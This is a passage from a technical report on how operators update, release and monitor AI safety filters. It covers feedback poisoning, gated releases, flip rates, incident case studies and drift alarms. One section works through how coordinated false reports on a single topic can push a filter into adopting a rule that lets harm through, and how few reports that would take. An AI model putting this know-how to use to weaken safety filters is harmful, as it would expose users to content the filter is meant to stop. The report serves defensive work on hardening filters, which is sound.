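*Membrane* (2026) tested both aims on a memory that stores harmful cases alongside similar harmless ones. When 20% of the feedback was false, the jailbreak success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Both effects were small partly because the system retrieved the poisoned entries only 2.3% to 7.5% of the time, and a further check removed at least a third of those it retrieved.

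In both studies, making the system block more was easier than making it let harm through. In SED, this is because the system learns only from episodes it classifies as harmful, which gives it little opportunity to become more lenient. Filters such as LiSA, which accept corrections in both directions, lack that protection. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), it is unresolved whether the evidence used to update such filters is safe, even where the updates improve detection.

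### Random errors and coordinated reports

LiSA, which turns user reports into written rules, still had an F1 of 0.917 when 20% of the reported labels were wrong. But Kim and colleagues chose which labels to flip independently and at random, and only from reports of real mistakes. If the filter had wrongly allowed a request, the correct label was "refuse", and flipping it gave "allow", the same as the filter's original decision. These false reports could still lead to bad rules, but none of them had a correct decision directly labeled as wrong, which is what a manipulator would submit.

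Random errors spread across topics, so genuine reports usually outnumber them on each one. If a filter receives 200 reports on ten topics, 40 of them false, and the software counts each topic separately, a topic averages 16 genuine reports and 4 false ones. LiSA's confidence score rises with supporting reports and falls with contradictory ones, and a broad rule needs a score of at least 0.55.

| How the 40 false reports fall | Genuine and false reports on one topic | Score of the correct rule | Score of the false rule |
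|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across ten topics | 16 and 4 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| All on one topic | 16 and 40 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

In both cases 20% of the reports are false, but when the false ones all concern one topic, the false rule takes effect instead of the correct one. Random errors would rarely do this, because with 20 reports on a topic and a 20% chance that each is false, false reports outnumber genuine ones on fewer than one topic in 1,000.

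A real campaign could succeed with far fewer reports than in the example, which assumes 16 genuine reports on the targeted topic. If the filter already handles the topic correctly, users have no mistakes to report, so five false reports, or 2.5% of the 200, would be enough to create a broad rule. A false rule that blocks legitimate requests will probably bring complaints that count against it, but one that lets harm through may bring none and so could last much longer.

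LiSA's score also counts reports rather than people. Twenty uncontradicted reports earn a score of 0.87 whether they come from twenty honest users or from one person with twenty accounts. The calculation treats each report as separate evidence, which it isn't if the reporters have agreed on what to report. Survey statisticians correct for such overlap by replacing the number of reports, n, with an effective number,

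n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between reports. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty reports carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the score falls to 0.36. An operator rarely knows the correlation, but even a rough guess shows how much the score depends on independence.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing a coordinated campaign. They corrupted 10% of the feedback labels, all on examples of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads). The final F1 was 0.83 for their own system, VEPA, and 0.78 for LiSA. These scores cover all kinds of risk in the test, so testers would need separate scores for prompt injection to tell whether either system still stopped it. If a filter was right 90% of the time on each of ten equally common topics, and then began getting every case on one topic wrong, it would still be right 81% of the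 time overall.

VEPA's evidence requirement offers some protection against false labels, because in these tests VEPA learned from a random half of all decisions, including correct ones, instead of only from complaints. A rule needs 13 supporting labels if no label contradicts it, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. Each honest label against a false rule therefore means that the rule needs about 19 more false labels. But a single false label can also deactivate a good rule that has only just qualified, until about 19 more labels support it.

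### Confirmation by people

In Sangfor's system, SESG, staff still confirm each threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the system "hard to poison". That is a reasonable expectation, but they don't report testing the system against attempts to poison it.

The step takes little staff time when few threats arrive. Each round takes about two hours, so the 15 threats between April and June would have taken roughly 30 hours, but staff also have to examine groups of unusual conversations that turn out to be harmless. People could deliberately create more of these groups to delay the review of real threats.

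Confirming that an attack is real also doesn't show what the filter will learn from it. The attack in Noor and Jiang's experiment and the spam sent to SpamBayes were both real, and staff could have confirmed them and still ended up with a filter that blocked legitimate use. They would also have needed to check the resulting rule or decisions, which takes longer, especially when the change is in the weights, where nobody can read it.

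Pairing each attack with similar legitimate requests reduces the problem. SESG does this in its training data. When Noor and Jiang gave SED a matching legitimate example along with the attack, the share of legitimate requests completed rose from 52% to 82% on one model and from 44% to 72% on another. Someone has to choose these examples. On the first model, a single example didn't protect every kind of request, and requests to add several people at once succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs.

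### Limits on any one source

An operator can count each account only once, however many reports it sends. Twenty reports from one account would then score 0.22 instead of 0.87. But twenty careful reports from a customer's security team would also count as one, so a real gap might stay open longer. A harm that only one customer encounters might never be reported by enough accounts.

The limit also fails if one person can open twenty accounts. Operators can count only verified accounts or treat everyone in one organisation as a single source, but this requires more personal data and gives anonymous users less influence. They also have to choose the right unit for the limit. A limit of 1% of messages wouldn't have protected SpamBayes, because a few very long messages had a disproportionate effect.

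*SAFE-Mem* (2026), developed for the memory of AI assistants rather than for filters, stores what each source claims but restricts which claims can guide the assistant's actions. On GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the attacker's planted text in 38% of attacks but retrieved it for the targeted request in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% without a defence. Attacks still succeeded 2.6% of the time. Signing a planted document with the account owner's name didn't give its claims more authority.

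A filter could similarly store every user report as a claim, and let it change decisions only after someone with authority over the policy accepts it. Ordinary users of most public services have no such authority, so this would amount to human confirmation and take the same staff time.

### Tests that users cannot affect

Software can test a proposed change to a filter on examples that outsiders couldn't have influenced. Nelson and colleagues tried an early version of this, training small filters with and without each new message and rejecting the message if it caused too many errors on other mail. The check caught every broad attack message in their test without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't recognise an attack aimed at a single message the attacker expected, because the test mail contained nothing like that message. An attacker may therefore evade such a check by choosing a topic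 that its examples don't cover.

Noor and Jiang addressed this by generating the test from the proposed rule. For example, if SED proposed a rule about adding people to channels, a model wrote eight legitimate requests of that kind, and the software checked whether the rule would block them. It also checked whether the rule distinguished requests made by authorised users from other requests. SED then had to narrow any rule that was too broad. The share of legitimate requests completed rose from 52% to 88% on one model but only from 44% to 60% on the other. Some failures remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously. Each new rule also needs several extra model calls, and the test can miss legitimate uses that the model's requests don't cover.

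Users must not be able to influence the test examples. SESG's tests for new threats come largely from live traffic, so users write much of the text even though staff keep the examples separate from the training data. These tests are realistic, but people who send a lot of traffic can affect what the tests contain. Test cases written by staff avoid this problem, but they take more work and resemble real requests less.

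The same caution applies to automatic threshold changes. Nelson and colleagues let SpamBayes recalculate its thresholds from mail that included the attack messages. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it labeled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail.

### Waiting before a change takes effect

A delay gives staff time to notice a sudden burst of similar reports and honest users time to contradict them. None of the filter studies measured how much this helps. It probably helps little against false rules that let harm through, since few people report such mistakes. The network experiments also suggest that attackers willing to spread their effort over weeks could wait out the delay.

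Delaying updates also leaves real gaps in the filter open for longer. An operator could delay only the changes that make the filter more lenient, which would prolong false blocks instead. But then a campaign to make the filter block legitimate use would take effect at once. To limit that damage, the operator could let new blocking rules expire after a few days unless staff confirm them, and review appeals against those rules first.

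## Testing and releasing a new version

Gated updates are safe only if the tests can stop a bad version and staff can undo one that gets through. Two companies have published how they release changes to deployed filters. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes the platform that Cisco uses to protect its customers' AI applications. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the filter that Uber puts around its customer-facing agents.

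Cisco's filter combines machine-learning models, signatures (rules that match patterns in text) and the logic that turns their results into a decision. Uber's filter is an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that reads lists of what a particular agent may and may not do and outputs "allow" or "block". Uber's staff usually change the lists, not the model.

Uber reports that it blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production and misses fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. Neither company says how often its tests stopped a release, so the papers are better evidence of how to design a procedure than of how well it works. They also don't name a decision-maker for every step, so some of the assignments in this table are suggestions.

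| Step | Who decides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the reason | The owner of the filtering policy | The approved policy doesn't cover the change |
| 2. Build an immutable candidate | The engineer responsible for the filter | A component has no fixed version |
| 3. Test offline | Nobody on the day, because staff set the limits beforehand | The candidate exceeds any limit |
| 4. Review the flips | Reviewers who didn't build the candidate | A serious new miss, or a group of flips that nobody can explain |
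| 5. Run in shadow mode | The same reviewers | Flips on live traffic that the offline test didn't show, or slow responses |
| 6. Release to a small share of traffic | The engineer on call, or software acting on preset limits | Errors, delays or blocks above the limits |
| 7. Widen | The release manager, at each stage | The same limits, or a rise in confirmed complaints |
| 8. Keep the old version ready | The engineer on call, who needs nobody's permission to restore it | A rehearsal in which the old version doesn't come back |

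### The reason and the candidate

Staff begin by writing down why the filter should change and which decisions they expect to change. At Uber, the reason may be a new agent function, a new attack, a shift in what users ask, or mistakes that people have confirmed. A bank might write that it wants to block requests for gambling help and expects about 300 more flags a day, all about gambling. Reviewers can later compare this prediction with the decisions that actually changed. If the new version also blocks questions about tax on lottery winnings, they will know that change was unintended.

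Uber uses software to group the filter's errors and suggest new wording for the lists. The software can't relabel examples, approve its own suggestions or change the policy in use.

An engineer then builds the candidate. At Uber, staff edit a working copy of the lists, and when they apply it to a policy, software copies it into a deployment snapshot. The snapshot holds four lists: the allowed and forbidden intents for users' requests, and the same for the agent's answers. Later edits to the working copy don't affect the snapshot. If a live or shadow policy already uses a set of lists, staff clone the set and edit the clone. The same snapshot goes through every later stage, so the tests cover the version users will get. If the snapshot fails at any stage, the active policy doesn't change.

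A snapshot protects only the lists and settings it contains. Uber also keeps a central list of attack patterns that applies to all its agents, so staff need to add each pattern only once. This is useful against a fast-moving attack, but it can change how an agent's filter decides while the agent's own four lists stay the same. An operator with a shared list should number the list's versions and record which one each candidate was tested with. Each filter version should also include its settings. Uber's system rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit before the classifier reads them, so changing that limit would change decisions.

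Cisco makes every component immutable, so engineers install a new version of a filter next to the old one instead of updating it in place. A central program sends each customer's requests to one or the other. Because a fixed model always gives the same prompt the same score, software can store and reuse the scores, and repeating a test takes little compute when only the signatures have changed. Cisco's staff often need to repeat tests because they use signatures to correct systematic errors that they find while testing a new model. The model combined with the changed signatures is a new candidate, and the earlier results no longer fully apply to it.

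Swanda and colleagues use two release paths, depending on a change's risk. New signatures have fairly predictable effects, so they go through three environments. Software first scans all stored prompts with the new signatures, and staff inspect every difference from the previous signatures' results. Software then runs the complete filter on a large collection of prompts, and finally staff release the signatures to customers gradually. New models and decision logic can change decisions unexpectedly, so they go through eight steps that take days to weeks. Shadow mode is optional for signatures but required for new models and decision logic.

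### Limits on both kinds of error

Uber tests each candidate version offline on three sets of examples. A "golden" set contains clear cases that every version should get right, an adversarial set contains attacks and difficult boundary cases, and a third set comes from live traffic. The candidate must meet preset thresholds on all three.

The change can't be tested on the examples that prompted it. Uber doesn't split near-duplicates, parts of the same conversation or variants from one attack campaign between the examples used to make the change and those used to test it. If an attacker sent 200 versions of a prompt and staff used 100 of them to write a rule, testing on the other 100 would make the rule look much better than it was. Uber also limits how many examples can come from any one source.

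Swanda and colleagues point out that a filter test is unworkable if the error rate of its labels exceeds the false-block rate it has to measure. Suppose an operator allows a false-block rate of 0.1% and tests on 100,000 examples labelled legitimate, of which 0.5% are actually harmful. A perfect filter would block those 500 examples and appear to have a false-block rate of 0.5%, five times the limit.

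Uber reduces labelling work by having a stronger model judge live examples without seeing the filter's decision. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that both models make.

A gate needs separate limits on false blocks and misses, because a change can easily improve one at the expense of the other. If it checked only false blocks, it would approve a filter that allowed everything. In Pal and colleagues' tests, a filter with a refined list of permitted intents let through 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. Adding a list of forbidden intents reduced the misses to 2.0% but raised the false blocks to 8.2%, so a gate that checked only misses would have approved the new version.

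Averages can hide a loss in one language in the same way. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests in a test are in English and 10% are in Thai. The new version raises recall from 90% to 92% in English but lowers it from 80% to 66% in Thai. Overall recall rises from 89.0% to 89.4%, although the filter now misses 34% of the harmful requests in Thai, up from 20%. In *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that limits on serious failures should hold for each affected group and not only on average.

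Setting a separate limit for each category of harm and language requires large tests. If a filter catches all 30 harmful Thai requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no misses in 300 requests, it could be as high as about 1%. Having many limits also produces false alarms. Ten categories of harm in twelve languages make 120 combinations, and if each has a 5% chance of failing by chance alone, about six will fail even when the new version is as good as the old one. Staff can retest those six on fresh examples if they set this rule before seeing the results. Otherwise they may keep retesting until the new version passes.

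The candidate has to meet its limits against both the previous version and the anchor set. Comparison with the previous version on recent traffic shows what users will notice, including changes on attacks too new for the anchor set. Comparison with the reference version on the anchor set stops small permitted losses from adding up. An operator might set limits like these for each category and language:

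| Measure | Against the previous version | Against the reference version, on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, severe harm | No increase | No increase |
| Misses, other harm | At most 2 points more | At most 3 points more |
| False blocks | At most 0.2 points more | At most 0.3 points more |

The anchor set becomes a less reliable test with use, even if nobody trains on it. Ariq and Shahid note that every decision to accept or reject a candidate reveals something about the anchors. Engineers who adjust a rejected candidate until it passes are gradually fitting the filter to those cases. An operator can add new cases from time to time, run the reference version on them, and keep the old ones so that the comparison continues.

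### Reading the flips

Test scores show how many mistakes each version makes, but not whether they are the same mistakes. Abbas and colleagues measure the difference between consecutive versions with a disagreement rate,

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)),

where g_t(x) is the decision of version t on request x. In other words, D is the share of requests on which the two versions decide differently.

Suppose both versions process the same million requests, and each flags 2,000 of them, but only 1,200 are the same.

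| | New version flags | New version allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Old version allows | 800 | 997,200 | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Both versions have a flag rate of 0.2%, so a dashboard would show no change. There are 1,600 flips, which makes D 0.16%. D is small because both versions allow nearly everything, and it would be only 0.4% even if they had no flags in common. Relative to the old flags, the change is large, because the new version drops 800 of the 2,000, or 40%.

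D doesn't show which version is right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure that does, the negative flip rate. It is the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, divided by the total number of cases. To calculate it, people have to label the flips. In the example, they might find this:

| Flip | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
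| Flagged before, allowed now | 500 new misses | 300 corrected false blocks |
| Allowed before, flagged now | 450 corrected misses | 350 new false blocks |

There are 850 negative flips, a rate of 0.085%, and 750 positive ones. The new version therefore makes 100 more mistakes than the old one, with 50 more misses and 50 more false blocks. The reviewers learned this by reading 1,600 requests instead of a million. When both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so those requests can't affect the difference between them. Those requests do affect each version's total number of mistakes, and the reviewers still don't know how many harmful requests both versions allowed.

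A low negative flip rate can be misleading when the new version makes few mistakes, because the rate can't exceed the new version's overall error rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. If a new version is wrong on 100 of 5,000 test cases, and the old version got 60 of those right, the negative flip rate is only 1.2%, but 60% of the new version's errors are new.

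*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on all the old data plus new data improves a model but still produces a high negative flip rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that in security software, a new model can have a lower error rate and still miss samples that its predecessor caught. The new model can also lose robustness and recognise an attack in its original form but miss a slightly altered version that the old model would have caught. The test should therefore include altered versions of old attacks.

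*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed constant, and adopts this kind of limit itself. A limit of zero is too strict for a whole filter, because retraining changes some decisions at random and almost no retrained version would pass. It is reasonable for the golden set and the most serious harms, where staff can examine every case. A small limit in each category is more practical for the rest.

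At Cisco, the threat intelligence team and the model owners review the differences between versions, looking at both patterns and individual cases. Reviewers can first check a sample of the flips expected from the recorded reason, then set that group aside. Of the remaining flips, new misses in severe categories need the most attention, followed by any cluster on one subject or in one language. If there are too many flips to read, staff can label a random sample from each of the four cells above and scale up the results.

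Reviewers should also refer a flip to the policy's owner if the new version blocks something harmful that the approved policy allows.

Abbas and colleagues warn that D counts only changes in the type of outcome. If both versions escalate a request, but the old one sends it to a capable fallback model and the new one to a weak model, D counts no change. An operator who uses several fallback models should count escalation to each one as a separate type of outcome.

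### From shadow mode to full release

Offline examples never match live traffic completely, so the candidate next runs in shadow mode. Uber runs each candidate on a sample of live traffic, and staff examine the requests on which it and the active policy disagree. Pal and colleagues stress that a disagreement isn't in itself an error by the candidate, since the active policy may be wrong. When Cisco can't use customers' prompts, it checks whether the flag rate rises on synthetic or previously captured prompts.

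Shadow mode also shows whether the candidate is fast enough. Uber wants 90% of calls to its filter to finish within 100 milliseconds, because users wait for them. In load tests, the filter met this target at up to 50 requests per second, but the slowest 1% of calls took longer than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second. A filter that runs out of time has to block the request or let it through unchecked, so a slow version can cause false blocks or misses even if it classifies requests accurately.

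Shadow mode can't show how people would react to the candidate's decisions, because users never see them. A user who is wrongly blocked may rephrase the question several times, and an attacker may look for a gap. Shadow mode also provides little evidence about rare traffic. If 0.1% of a million daily requests are in one language and the flag rate is 0.2%, the filter flags about two requests a day in that language. Most of the evidence for rare languages has to come from offline tests.

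After shadow mode, staff let the candidate make real decisions on a small share of traffic. Uber calls this a limited enforcing rollout, and an independent reviewer has to approve every activation in production. A small share exposes large failures quickly but not subtle ones. If a filter receives 1% of a million daily requests and flags 0.2% of them, it flags about 20 a day, and that number varies by 4 or 5 by chance. After one day, staff couldn't tell a flag rate of 0.2% from one of 0.25%. But a fault that blocked 5% of requests would produce about 21 flags in the first hour instead of one.

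The new version should first go to a small, random selection of accounts. If software assigned each request to a version separately, the same user could get an answer and then a block for the same question. An attacker could also resend a prompt until it reached the more lenient version.

Staff then widen the release in stages, for example to 5%, 25% and 100% of traffic. Each stage should last long enough for them to receive the slowest signal that could make them stop the release. If users' appeals take a day to reach reviewers, a one-hour stage is too short to show an increase in false blocks. Content that the filter wrongly allows draws few complaints however long the stage lasts, so staff also have to read a sample of what the new version allows.

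If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and restores the previous snapshot. Cisco sends customers' requests back to the previous version, which is still running. Both methods are fast because nobody has to rebuild anything. But the old version works as before only if no model that supplies its input has changed. Rollback also reopens any gap that the new version closed, so staff may need a temporary rule against the attack that prompted the update.

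### Two fast updates that went wrong

Security companies have long released new detection rules faster than new software, for the same reason that operators want to update safety filters quickly. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have both published accounts of such an update failing. Their products protect computers and websites and aren't AI safety filters. Neither failure was simply a model making worse judgements, so the incidents are evidence about release procedures, not about testing a classifier.

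CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, the company released new detection content that crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the content at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

The fault had been in the software for months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of content listed 21 input fields, while the software supplied only 20. Earlier content accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The July content required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. A program that checked new content beforehand had approved the July content because it was also written for 21 fields.

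CrowdStrike released its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release detection content in stages, relying instead on the checking program, a stress test in March and the success of four earlier releases of the same type. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that using it was safe. Similarly, fifty successful updates to a filter's rules would be little evidence that the first rule to use a new feature is safe.

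Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the field count, made the software check for missing values, and began testing every new piece of content instead of only the first of each type. New content now goes to a small group first and then to larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage. Customers can choose when and where to receive it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new tests and stages as complete by 6 August.

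Withdrawing the content didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the incident. An operator whose filter runs on its own servers can restore an old version for everyone at once, but an operator whose filter runs on customers' devices has to plan for devices that can't receive the correction.

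Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 came from an automatic update. The company carries traffic for other organisations' websites, and its bot-management product scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. Every five minutes, software rebuilt the list of features that the scoring model uses and sent it to the whole network. A change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates, and it grew from about 60 features to more than the limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025).

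On the newer version of Cloudflare's network software, the program failed and visitors saw error pages. On the older version, every request got a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. This second failure is the closest parallel to a safety filter, because the scores became meaningless while the customers' thresholds stayed the same.

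An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, but Cloudflare didn't stop generating new files until 14:24. At first only some of the rebuilt files were bad, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and staff suspected an attack. They had to stop the automatic rebuilding before restoring an old file, because a new bad one could otherwise have replaced it within minutes. For the same reason, an operator has to pause an adapting filter's learning before rolling it back.

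This case also lacked a staged release. Cloudflare (2026) says new software had to pass checks at several stages, starting with employees' traffic, while configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. This caused a second outage on 5 December 2025, when staff were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

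Cloudflare has since built a system, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and automatically reverses them if the effects are bad. Each team defines in advance what counts as failure and what to do about it. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If no old file is available, it lets the traffic through.

An AI safety filter can also use the first of these fallbacks, but not always the second. Letting requests through unchecked may be right for a filter against rude language, but a filter against help with biological weapons should block any request it can't check.

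Cloudflare also sends some changes to its free customers first. This limits the commercial damage from a faulty change, but Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe harm should hold equally for low-value and high-value requests. Free users may also make different requests from paying users, so a version that works for free users may fail for paying users. An operator of a safety filter therefore has good reason to release a new version first to its own employees and then to a random share of all users.

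### An emergency path

A full release can take days or weeks, which is too slow for some attacks. Cisco uses signatures as interim protection while it retrains a model, and this is a good basis for an emergency path. Cloudflare's December outage shows the danger of releasing an urgent change everywhere at once, so an emergency path should shorten the tests and stages without skipping any.

The change should be a narrow rule, written for one known attack. Suppose a jailbreak that begins with a fixed paragraph is spreading on a forum. The engineer on call writes a rule that blocks prompts containing a distinctive part of that paragraph, and a second person checks it. Software runs the rule on the last million requests and finds 340 matches. The two read them all and find 334 attacks and 6 legitimate messages, from people asking what the paragraph does. They accept the 6 false blocks, apply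 the rule to 5% of traffic for ten minutes to check that nothing breaks, and then apply it to everyone. The whole process could take about an hour.

Attackers will soon reword the paragraph and the rule will stop working, but it only has to last until a retrained filter can recognise the attack in other words. A broader rule would last longer but would block more legitimate requests, and staff couldn't check it properly in an hour. Software can keep emergency rules narrow by rejecting any that match more than, say, 0.1% of recent traffic.

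If the rule later matches far more requests than it did in the test, software should alert the engineer, who reads a sample and can switch the rule off.

Every emergency rule expires automatically, for example after 14 days, unless staff renew it. Letting a rule expire changes the filter and can reopen the gap it closed, so the owner should get a warning a few days before, and the rule should lapse during working hours. Before the rule expires, staff run the original attack against the current version of the filter without the rule. If the attack still works, they renew the rule once and make the retraining more urgent.

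The review follows within a day or two and includes someone who wasn't involved. The reviewers check whether the rule stopped the attack, which legitimate requests it blocked, and whether the approved policy covers it. If the policy doesn't, its owner has to approve an amendment or remove the rule. The reviewers also check whether the case was urgent. If staff use the emergency path every week, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and the operator should speed it up.

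Cisco also uses signatures to correct serious false blocks, but an exception added quickly may let harmful requests through unnoticed. When a new release causes the false blocks, rolling it back is safer because the old version has already passed its tests. If the old version has the same fault, staff can send the affected requests to human reviewers until a corrected version is ready.

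## Detecting drift in a running filter

After a release, the operator still has to check that the filter's decisions follow the approved policy. Five kinds of signal can help, and each misses failures that another would catch.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate by category | A sudden break, such as a rule that blocks everything | Changes that offset each other, and harm too rare to move the rate |
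| Repeated runs of the anchor set | A changed decision on a known case | New attacks, and requests unlike the stored cases |
| Human review of sampled traffic | False blocks among blocked requests, and misses among allowed ones | Rare misses, unless the sample is very large or well targeted |
| Appeals | False blocks that users notice | Nearly all misses |
| Comparison of the running version with the approved one | An unapproved edit, or a server left on an old version | Bad decisions by the approved version, and changes to a model that a supplier runs |

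### Steady numbers from a failing filter

Suppose a filter handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 1,900 legitimate requests, so it flags 1,995 in all. Then an update makes it miss 50 of the 95 harmful requests it used to catch. The number of flags falls to 1,945, but a count of this size varies by about 45 from chance alone, so the flag rate looks normal even though the filter catches less than half as many harmful requests as before.

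Tracking the flag rate separately for each category helps. If all 50 requests belonged to a category that usually has 60 flags a day, a fall to 10 would be obvious. The operator still wouldn't know whether the filter had failed or the attackers had stopped. A new attack that the filter has never caught doesn't lower any count. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note that a filter's block rate doesn't capture harm from such attacks because it arrives as allowed traffic.

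Steady confidence is no better as evidence that a filter still works. In the embedding experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, confidence fell only slightly while the classifier's performance dropped to chance. Sandoval and Topcu found that confidence is also a poor signal of ordinary misses. They trained two error detectors for Llama Guard 3, one on the filter's confidence score and one on its internal activations. On one dataset, the confidence detector caught 22% of the harmful items that the filter had let through, and the activation detector caught 70%. The filter often assigns high confidence to its wrong "safe" labels, so the score is little help in finding them.

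Rerunning the anchor set tests the filter's decisions directly. A frozen filter should decide each case the same way every time, so even one changed decision is worth investigating unless the case is very close to the threshold. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a language model's output probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because servers batch requests and may use different hardware. Staff can rerun a borderline case several times before treating it as a change. If the filter learns in service, they also have to keep the anchor cases out of its training data.

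Passing a set of test prompts doesn't show that the filter handles this week's traffic well. An OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, warns that handcrafted prompts and adversarial examples are a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and that results on them may not correlate well with behaviour in deployment.

The version check requires the fewest resources of the five. When someone approves a version, software calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any component changes. Every server regularly reports the fingerprint of what it is running. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt (its standing instructions). Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A fingerprint check could have exposed an unapproved prompt as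 soon as a server loaded it. In a filter that learns in service, the fingerprint changes with every update, so this check works only for the parts that are supposed to stay fixed.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new version misses 8% of harmful requests when the old one missed 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of harmful cases needed for each version is about

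n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real change. The formula gives 1,055 cases per version, and a slightly more exact one gives about 1,060. Smaller changes need far more cases, such as about 3,800 per version to detect a rise from 5% to 6.5%.

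These figures assume that each version gets a separate sample. If staff run both versions on the same cases, only the cases where the versions disagree matter, and staff need fewer cases overall. Suppose the new version misses 4% of all cases that the old one caught, and catches 1% that the old one missed. The miss rate still rises by 3 points, but about 430 cases are enough to detect the rise.

Staff can't collect 1,000 harmful cases by reading random traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 10 million requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Blocked traffic is much easier to check. By reading 200 randomly chosen blocked requests, staff can estimate the share of false blocks to within about 7 percentage points.

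Operators therefore need two things to find misses: stored test cases, which cover known attacks, and targeted samples, which may turn up new ones. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.70 handles a million requests a day and misses 20 harmful ones. Twelve of those are among the 5,000 allowed requests that scored between 0.50 and 0.70. Reviewers who read only those 5,000 find about one miss per 417 requests, compared with about one per 50,000 in a random sample of all requests.

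They would never find the other eight, which the filter allowed with high confidence. An operator can find some of those by also sampling requests that a different filter would have blocked or that resemble a recent attack. A small random sample is still worth reading, because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

Staff have to record how likely each request was to be selected so that they can weight the results. If they read one in ten of the requests in a high-risk group, each miss they find represents about ten misses in that group. Without this weighting, a targeted sample makes the filter look much worse than it is.

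### Testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on about one day in 20, even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With ten categories, false alarms would average one every two days, and staff would soon stop investigating them. A stricter daily limit would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change, because each test uses only that day's data.

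CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small excesses over time. Suppose staff send the filter 200 new attacks every day. It normally misses 10 of them, or 5%, and staff want to notice a rise to 16, or 8%. They choose 13, halfway between the two, as the reference value. Each day they update a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's misses − 13).

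The total tends to return to zero while the filter behaves normally, and it climbs if misses stay high. Staff investigate when it exceeds 10. In this example, the filter gets worse on day 5:

| Day | Misses out of 200 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 17 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 (alarm) |

A daily test at the 5% level would have raised the alarm two days earlier, because its limit would be 16 misses. But it would have raised a false alarm about every three weeks. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM settings here produce less than one false alarm a year and detect a rise in the miss rate to 8% in about four days on average. A daily test with a similar false alarm rate would need a limit of 21 misses, which a filter with an 8% miss rate would reach on only one day in eight.

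The reference value has to stay fixed, like the reference version for the anchor set. Otherwise, a slow decline may never raise the total.

### An alarm that needs no labels

Sandoval and Topcu combined a test of this kind with an estimate of the filter's errors, so that the monitor doesn't have to wait for people to label traffic. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, trains simple probes on an existing filter's internal activations, using examples labelled under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the chance that an "allow" decision is correct, and the other does the same for "block" decisions. The system reverses a decision that is more likely wrong than right. The monitor counts how often the estimated chance falls below 50% and how often it falls below 95%, and it raises an alarm if either count stays high for long enough.

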